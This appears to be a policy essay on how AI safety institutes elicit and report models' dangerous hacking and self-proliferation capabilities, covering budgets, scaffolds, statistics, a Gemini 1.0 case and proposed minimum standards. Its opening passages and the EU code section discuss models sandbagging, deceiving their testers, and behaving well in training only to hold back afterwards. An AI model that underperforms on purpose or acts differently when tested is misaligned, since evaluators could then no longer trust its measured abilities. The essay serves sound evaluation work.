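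Fine-tuning is the main defence, but it becomes harder when the model is more capable than its testers. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can write training examples for a kind of attack that humans have not discovered. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tested whether weaker supervisors could recover a stronger model's ability. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, the model gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time, and much weaker models supervised its training. Combining training examples with reinforcement learning reliably recovered its ability in mathematics, science and coding.

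The method works only if the model can't tell training from real use, according to MATS, the research programme behind the study. Otherwise, the model can do well in training and hold back again afterwards. The tasks also had checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to long hacking runs.

### When a negative finding can still be useful

Barnett and Thiergart are right that a test can't prove an absolute upper limit on a model's ability. But a government may only need to know that a particular attacker is unlikely to succeed in the next few months, and there are several ways to support that narrower claim.

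**Safety margins.** A developer can act before a model reaches the dangerous level. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds, so that an attacker with a somewhat better setup than the tester's would still fall short. How far a margin can be trusted depends on the evidence about past gains from better setups. Suppose an agent becomes useful to criminals when it solves half of a task suite, and a model solves 10%. The 40-point margin is reassuring if better settings have never added more than 20 points for similar models on similar tasks. It would not have been enough for GPT-4 Turbo, which gained 66 points from a new scaffold on the first attempt.

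Some developers also use easier tasks as an early warning, assuming that models will pass these before they become dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that a model could gain the easier and the dangerous abilities at the same time, or gain both between two rounds of testing. Frequent testing helps with the second problem but not the first.

To match elicitation effort to realistic attackers, UK AISI suggests considering an attacker's skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A tester can reasonably expect to do better than an amateur, especially with advantages such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safeguards. It is much harder to compare a tester with a government's hackers, who may have private collections of software flaws to train the model on. A tester also loses much of the advantage if the developer publishes the model's parameters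 or someone steals them.

Companies do not always compare their elicitation methods with what likely attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a framework in which one company promised to use prompting, fine-tuning and tool use to avoid underestimating its models. The review gave the framework 50% on this criterion because it did not connect those methods to what such attackers would do.

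Attackers also have limited budgets. Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety research, says that evaluations should aim to find reliable upper bounds on agents' performance within available budgets. If $10,000 of varied attempts produces no success, a criminal with $1,000 will probably do no better with similar methods. A skilled attacker may also have little reason to use a model that is worse than a human hacker. This reasoning fails when prices fall, or when one success is valuable enough to justify a large budget.

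If an agent's capability curve is still rising at the cap, or if the agent gets further through the task with a larger budget, a tester can estimate what more compute would add. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for rare outputs. They estimate each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries and extrapolate to larger numbers. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

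This kind of forecast is most useful when the model and its settings stay the same and only the scale changes. It needs some sign of progress to extrapolate from, and it can't anticipate a new scaffold. UK AISI thinks elicitation experiments may also help forecast future models, because today's heavily tuned agent may show roughly what a later model will do without tuning. Barnett and Thiergart are more sceptical, since a breakthrough in training or elicitation could disrupt the trend.

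Testing every model as hard as possible would be expensive and often unnecessary. EU law requires the regulator to use proportionate measures, meaning ones that are suitable and necessary, and whose burden does not clearly outweigh their benefit. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which drew on workshops held by the EU AI Office, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk.

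Their example uses three sets of hacking tasks. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the sections of code that contain the flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw with this help is unlikely to manage without it, so failure is informative. Success is only a weak sign of danger, because a real attacker would have to find the flaw first. If the model succeeds, a regulator could require BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive.

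Starting with a quick test works best when the test makes the task easier but still gives the model good tools. Mougan and colleagues also mention plain prompting and multiple-choice questions as possible first steps. Failure under such limited elicitation is less reassuring for hacking, because an agent that can run code and check its work may succeed where the same model fails in a single reply.

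### A checklist and a model wording

A reader can use the following questions to judge how much a negative finding supports.

1. **Threat.** Which attacker, method and target does the finding cover, and why would a model that fails these tasks also fail at the real attack?
2. **Attempts.** How many attempts did the agent make at each task, and what is the highest success rate that the result leaves open?
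3. **Faults.** Did the tester check that each task was solvable in the same environment, and read the transcripts of the failures?
4. **Effort.** How do the prompts, scaffolds, tools, budget and fine-tuning compare with what the attacker could use? Were agents still making progress when they ran out of tokens?
5. **Recovery.** Has the same procedure recovered a known hidden ability from a model of similar strength?
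6. **Margin.** How far below the threshold was the result, and how much have better settings raised similar scores before?
7. **Expiry.** Which changes, such as a new version, a better scaffold or a fall in price, would require another test?

The answer to the first question should not assume what the test is meant to show. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of an evaluation that supports an inability claim but was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability.

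The wording of the finding should be just as specific. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities without its elicitation settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". An institute could write something like this:

> Model X completed none of the 12 tasks in 60 attempts at each. We used the prompts in the annex, a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt and two scaffolds. For the attempts as we ran them, this rules out an average success rate above 5% on a given task, at 95% confidence. We chose these settings to match a small criminal group with $5,000 to spend. We did not fine-tune the model. The result does not show what the model could do with other settings, and we will repeat the test if the developer releases a new version or a better scaffold becomes available.

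### Applying them to Gemini 1.0

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI agents could carry out tasks related to self-proliferation, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones, and the researchers started the agent ten times from a prepared state at the beginning of each. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 runs. The researchers estimated, with 97.5% probability, that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries.

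That figure looks like far stronger evidence than ten failures at each milestone, which are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% per milestone. It is small because the agent has to pass all four milestones, so the estimate multiplies four probabilities. Multiplying them is reasonable if the agent's weaknesses at the four milestones are unrelated. But if one poor prompt caused all the failures, a better prompt could fix them all at once.

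Even a small doubt about elicitation outweighs the published figure, as a rough calculation shows. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker has a scaffold that lets the model pass each of the four milestones 80% of the time, then the chance that a complete run succeeds is at least 0.05 × 0.8^4, or about 2%.

The number of tries also matters. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tries an agent could make before the 40 failures no longer supported 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task was below 1%. A try is one attempt at one milestone. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress, as it would if an attacker saved its work after each milestone.

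Both calculations assume that an agent does at least as well from a prepared state as it would after reaching the same point on its own. This assumption may be wrong. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates based on milestones can understate success on the complete task.

The 40 failures came from runs without human guidance, so they do not show what a person working with the agent could achieve. They also do not show whether the same procedure would have recovered a hidden ability. Deliberate underperformance is a smaller worry, because Goemans and colleagues considered it unlikely even in later models. The finding is clearly out of date as a guide to current models, but it may still be accurate for Gemini 1.0 with the original setup.

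A more careful statement of the result would be:

Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed none of the four milestones of "Implement paper" in ten unguided runs per milestone, starting from states we had prepared. For these settings, the result rules out with 95% confidence a success rate above 26% at a given milestone. If success at each milestone is independent, we estimate a 97.5% probability that a complete run would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries. This estimate does not cover other scaffolds, human guidance, later models or repeated tries that keep earlier progress.

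## Agreeing a minimum standard of elicitation

Readers can learn from a carefully worded report how hard a tester tried, but not whether that was hard enough. One institute might stop after a day and another after a month, and both could describe their settings honestly. A minimum standard would set the least work a tester must do before reporting what a model can or cannot do. Governments have so far agreed on general principles but very few specific numbers.

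### What governments have agreed

Four documents come closest to a standard. In February 2026 the Network's members listed their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they issued fuller guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The American draft NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm.

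| Document | Status | Who should follow it | Covers agent tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3 (July 2025) | Commitment by companies that sign | Signatories and the outside evaluators they use | Not separately, but scaffolds and tools are among the settings to adapt |
| NIST AI 800-2 (January 2026) | Voluntary draft | Developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Yes, for automated benchmarks |
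| Network consensus (February 2026) | Shared principles | Evaluators in general | In part; how to test whole AI systems is an open question |
| Network guidance (July 2026) | Best practice, not binding | Outside evaluators | No, though many of its practices apply |

In February, the Network's members agreed that evaluators should estimate a model's performance realistically. Depending on the purpose, that could mean its best performance or its performance in normal use. They also agreed that a report should describe the elicitation behind each result. They did not settle how much elicitation is enough or which measures evaluators should prioritise, "including in capability elicitation". The American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), describes the consensus as preliminary.

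The July guidance is more detailed and recommends separate tuning tasks, repeated trials and a record of each change and its effect. The members call tuning and scoring on the same data one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. But they set no minimum number of tokens, attempts or staff hours.

The guidance also leaves out agentic evaluations, which probably need such a minimum most. The members excluded them because these tests raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes. They instead refer readers to NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol that METR published in 2024, and two research papers, one on the reliability of agents and one on building benchmarks for them. They also point to UK AISI's results on hacking tasks for the effect of larger token budgets. These references contain plenty of advice, but none of it is an agreement between governments.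 After their Seoul meeting in July, the members planned to work on further practices, especially for agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

NIST AI 800-2 covers agents. CAISI released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University researchers objected in their comments that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted repeated runs to be a "fundamental protocol requirement". NIST's news list for CAISI showed no final version in early December 2026.

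The EU code has the strongest wording. Signatories must evaluate their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" that minimises the risk of underelicitation and of the model deceiving its testers. At a minimum, their elicitation must match the abilities of relevant "misuse actors" and the expected use of the model. A company therefore can't justify testing a model with only a bare prompt if its customers will run it in an elaborate scaffold.

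Companies choose whether to sign the code, but regulators have some ways to follow up. The European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duty falls on companies, not institutes such as UK AISI or CAISI. However, signatories must usually bring in independent evaluators who work to the same appendix, and an institute could fill that role.

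The meaning of "state of the art" changes as the field advances. It might have meant a few million tokens in 2025 and 100 million a year later. This keeps the rule from going out of date, but it also makes it easy to disagree about what the rule requires. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the reported practices of eight developers with the appendix. Its examples of adapting compute include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Either could be reasonable, but an institute can't use these examples to work out how large its own budget should be.

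### Five possible minimum rules

A minimum standard is useful only if outsiders can check it and testers can't easily meet it without doing the elicitation work. The incentive to skip that work grows as more depends on the result. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance.

The simplest rule is a minimum token budget, such as 50 million tokens per attempt. It rules out very low caps, and anyone with the logs can check it. But an agent may not use all the tokens it is allowed. The agents in the 2025 exercise had a tool for giving up, and some scaffolds end a run after a few repeated errors. An agent can also use millions of tokens repeatedly rereading its transcript. The rule would therefore need to cover how runs end as well as how to count tokens.

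Token floors also go out of date quickly. The 2025 exercise found little benefit beyond 1 million tokens, so a floor of 5 million would have seemed generous at the time. UK AISI has since reported that the latest models score higher on its hacking tasks with budgets above 100 million tokens. It also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on that test to make progress that earlier models could not.

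A floor tied to task length would last longer. Suppose an efficient agent needs 3 million tokens for a task that takes a skilled human an hour. Under the power law UK AISI found, a 20-hour task would need about 8 to 20 times as many, or 24 to 60 million. This is consistent with "The Last Ones", the 20-hour attack that no model completed with fewer than 30 million tokens. These figures are for efficient successful runs, so a floor meant to give most agents a fair chance should be several times higher.

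A shared reference scaffold would remove differences like those between the Singaporean and Korean institutes' software. It could be as simple as the ReAct agent already included in Inspect, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Network recommends standard software such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot because it reduces the risk of errors in home-made code.

Once developers know the reference scaffold, however, they can train their models to do well in it. A developer that wants a low score for dangerous abilities could instead leave its model bad at using the reference tools, even though the model works well in the developer's own product. Testing the model in that product too would help to catch this.

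The scaffold would also need updates as models change, and each update could make new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Institutes could rerun a few older models on the new version to measure how it changes their scores. If it adds 2 points to every model's score, a simple correction works. But if it adds 1 point for one model and 12 for another, institutes cannot reliably convert the scores of models that nobody reran.

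Another option is a set amount of expert effort, such as 20 working days per model. The EU code requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most cases. It also lists suitable qualifications, such as three years' work in a relevant field. A rule like this also puts pressure on developers to give longer access, because no institute can do 20 days of work in less than a week, which is all the time UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

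Hours are easy to record, but it is hard to check whether a tester spent most of them on paperwork or on an approach that clearly wasn't working. The Network's suggested record of each change and its effect would be better evidence of effort than a timesheet. The rule does not depend on any particular generation of models, but the amount of work that can be done in an hour can still change. If AI agents take over much of the tuning, an engineer or an attacker may be able to try in a day what used to take a month.

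A rule of parity with the developer would turn the Network's check for faults into a requirement. An institute could not publish a low score until it had roughly matched the developer's published result on a public benchmark or explained the gap. This takes little effort and can catch a badly hosted model or a broken tool. The institute would then run its private tasks, which usually have no developer's score to match.

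Letting the developer set the target is a weakness. A company can publish a low score on a dangerous task to make its model look safe, and matching that score would prove little. It can also publish the best of many runs to impress customers, and an honest tester may never match that result. A tester may also fall short by chance. With one attempt at each of Cybench's 40 tasks, the standard error can be as high as 8 points, so a 10-point shortfall might not mean that anything is wrong. The target changes with each new model, but once leading models solve almost every task in a public benchmark, even a poorly configured agent may pass.

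The last option is to keep raising the budget until the model's measured capability stops rising. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still extends a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve. In an invented example, a model attempts each of 71 tasks five times, and a task counts as within reach if at least two attempts succeed.

| Tokens per attempt | Tasks within reach | Average success rate |
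|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 48 | 55% |
| 20 million | 54 | 62% |
| 40 million | 57 | 68% |
| 80 million | 57 | 71% |

The minimum informative budget here would be about 40 million tokens. The average keeps rising after that because the model becomes more consistent on tasks it can already solve. For judging whether an attack is possible at all, the range of tasks the model can solve matters more than its consistency.

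The model may be able to solve some of the 14 tasks still classed as out of reach. If it solved a task on 20% of attempts, it would have a 74% chance of succeeding fewer than two times in five. Extra attempts at those 14 tasks would test this better than doubling the budget for every task again.

This rule adapts best to new models, because the budget depends on each model's results. But a bad scaffold can make the curve flatten early, so a tester who wants to finish quickly has little reason to fix it. The cost also grows with each doubling, and some models may not plateau within a public institute's budget. UK AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. For now, a workable version would be to double the budget until reach stops rising or the money runs out, and report which happened.

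### What a test costs a small institute

Suppose a small institute makes five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks, or 355 runs per model. UK AISI's runs cost $10 on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at that price the institute would spend $3,550 per model. At $60 a run, roughly the cost of UK AISI's most expensive runs, it would spend $21,300.

Trying four combinations of prompt and scaffold twice on each of 30 separate tasks adds 240 tuning runs, or $2,400 at the lower price. Staff will probably cost more than the model. If an engineer costs $800 a day, 20 working days come to $16,000. The total is then about $22,000 for one model, almost three-quarters of it for staff time. At $60 a run, the total would be about $52,000.

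Reducing the token budget may therefore save less than it seems. At the lower price, halving the cost of every run would save about $3,000 of the $22,000, but it could hide abilities the institute wants to measure. Reusing task environments and scaffolds that another institute has already debugged could save more and would make results easier to compare, although any faults in the shared software would affect both institutes.

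### What a poorer tester could leave out

The Network has not settled whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, or what testers with little money should prioritise. France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, addressed this in a post for the Seoul meeting. According to UK AISI's summary, the post recommends first working out which decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step. It also recommends starting with light tests, testing in more depth if there is a signal, and stating the limits of the work.

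If a model has already passed the threshold for concern with a simple setup, the institute can reasonably leave out further work on the scaffold, because a better one is not needed to show that the model passed. It can spend the money instead on confirming that the successes were genuine.

A model that appears no more capable than one already judged acceptable may also need less work. The EU code lets signatories skip independent evaluation of such a model only if it scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and there is no other known reason to think it riskier. This could exempt a more capable model if the light benchmarks use small token budgets, because a new model might match the reference model at 1 million tokens but be far ahead at 50 million. Comparing the two at least once at a high budget would reduce that risk.

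Testers can also run fewer attempts. If they only need to know whether at least one attempt in five succeeds, they can stop running a task after its first valid success. Suppose the agent always solves 35 of the 71 tasks and never solves the other 36. The solved tasks take one run each and the unsolved ones take five, for a total of 215 runs instead of 355. At $10 a run, that saves $1,400. In practice the saving would be smaller, because failed runs tend to use more tokens. Testers also lose information about how consistently the agent succeeds, and they should not report the result as an average success rate.

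The Network's members agreed in February that even evaluators with limited resources should use quality checks such as transcript analysis. A tester who can't read every transcript can read a sample of the failures, concentrating on tasks near the threshold. It also makes sense to keep checking tasks against known solutions, since every run on a broken task is wasted.

Containment should also be required. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents, including technical controls, monitoring for unexpected activity, and checking that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that run agents on long tasks with little supervision, and many high-budget tests run agents this way.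 An institute that can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills should leave the longest runs to an institute that can.

### Disclosing settings or standardising them

Institutes could agree to publish the settings they choose, rather than agree on common ones. This would take little effort, and testers with different purposes could all comply. The rule would also remain useful after any fixed token budget had become outdated. The Network's members already agree that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, asks evaluators working inside AI companies to be similarly open about their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms of the evaluation.

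But disclosure alone does not make results comparable. Readers can see that two budgets differed, but not what either model would have scored with the other's budget. A tester can also publish every detail of a poor setup, which may help experts spot the problem but does not show what the model could have done with a better one.

Some details are also sensitive, because a prompt or scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking could help criminals, and published tasks may end up in training data. In another post for the Seoul meeting, Canada's AI Safety Institute argued for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, with exceptions for details such as hacking datasets and ways around safeguards.

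Those exceptions leave most of the useful information available. The model version, token budget, number of attempts and submissions, and internet access matter a great deal for comparing results and would be of little use to an attacker. Institutes could publish these for every test and share sensitive prompts only with each other. The Network has not agreed how flexible report templates should be, but even a short list of compulsory items would help. Several important settings were missing from the comparison of British and American results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

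Institutes can also standardise how they choose settings without standardising the settings themselves. UK AISI did this internally in 2025, when it spent two months standardising how its teams ran elicitation experiments. It had found that existing methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. This is a good reason for institutes to agree on how to tune and document an agent, but to be wary of prescribing one setup for every purpose. For most settings, full disclosure is a better rule than uniformity, although comparing models still requires at least one run that every institute does the same way.

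### A common run and a best-effort run

A combined standard would ask each institute for a low-effort common run to compare models and a separate best-effort run to judge risk. Both runs would follow a check that the model and the tasks work properly.

| | Common run | Best-effort run |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the model compare with others? | Could a relevant attacker succeed with it? |
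| Tasks | All 71 | Tasks that matter to the threat and had no success in the common run |
| Scaffold and prompt | The same simple ReAct agent and prompt for every model | The best found on separate tuning tasks |
| Tokens per attempt | 2.5 million | Doubled until reach stops rising or the money runs out |
| Attempts | 5 per task | At least 5, with more for tasks near the threshold |
| Submissions and feedback | One submission, no feedback | Matched to what the attacker could do |
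| Fine-tuning | None | Included if the attacker could do it, and reported separately |
| Main result | Average success rate | Tasks reached at each budget, and the total spent |

If 50 million tokens cost $60, an attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens would cost at most $3, and the 355 attempts in the common run would cost at most $1,065. Suppose 20 relevant tasks remain unsolved. Five best-effort attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most $6,000. The two runs together would cost about $7,000, a third of the $21,300 for testing all 71 tasks at $60 per attempt. Tuning, staff time and any tokens beyond 50 million per attempt would be extra.

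UK AISI already does something similar by publishing two series of results, one at 2.5 million tokens and one at 50 million. It also reports how reliability and reach change with the budget, so readers can tell a weak model from one that had too little compute. The combined standard would extend this approach to other institutes and add a best-effort scaffold.

The two results have to stay separate, because comparing one model's common score with another's best-effort score would bring back the problem the common run is meant to solve. The common score is also easier to quote, so people may treat a low one as evidence of safety. An institute that has the resources for only the common run could still publish a useful comparison, but it should not report that a model lacks a dangerous capability.
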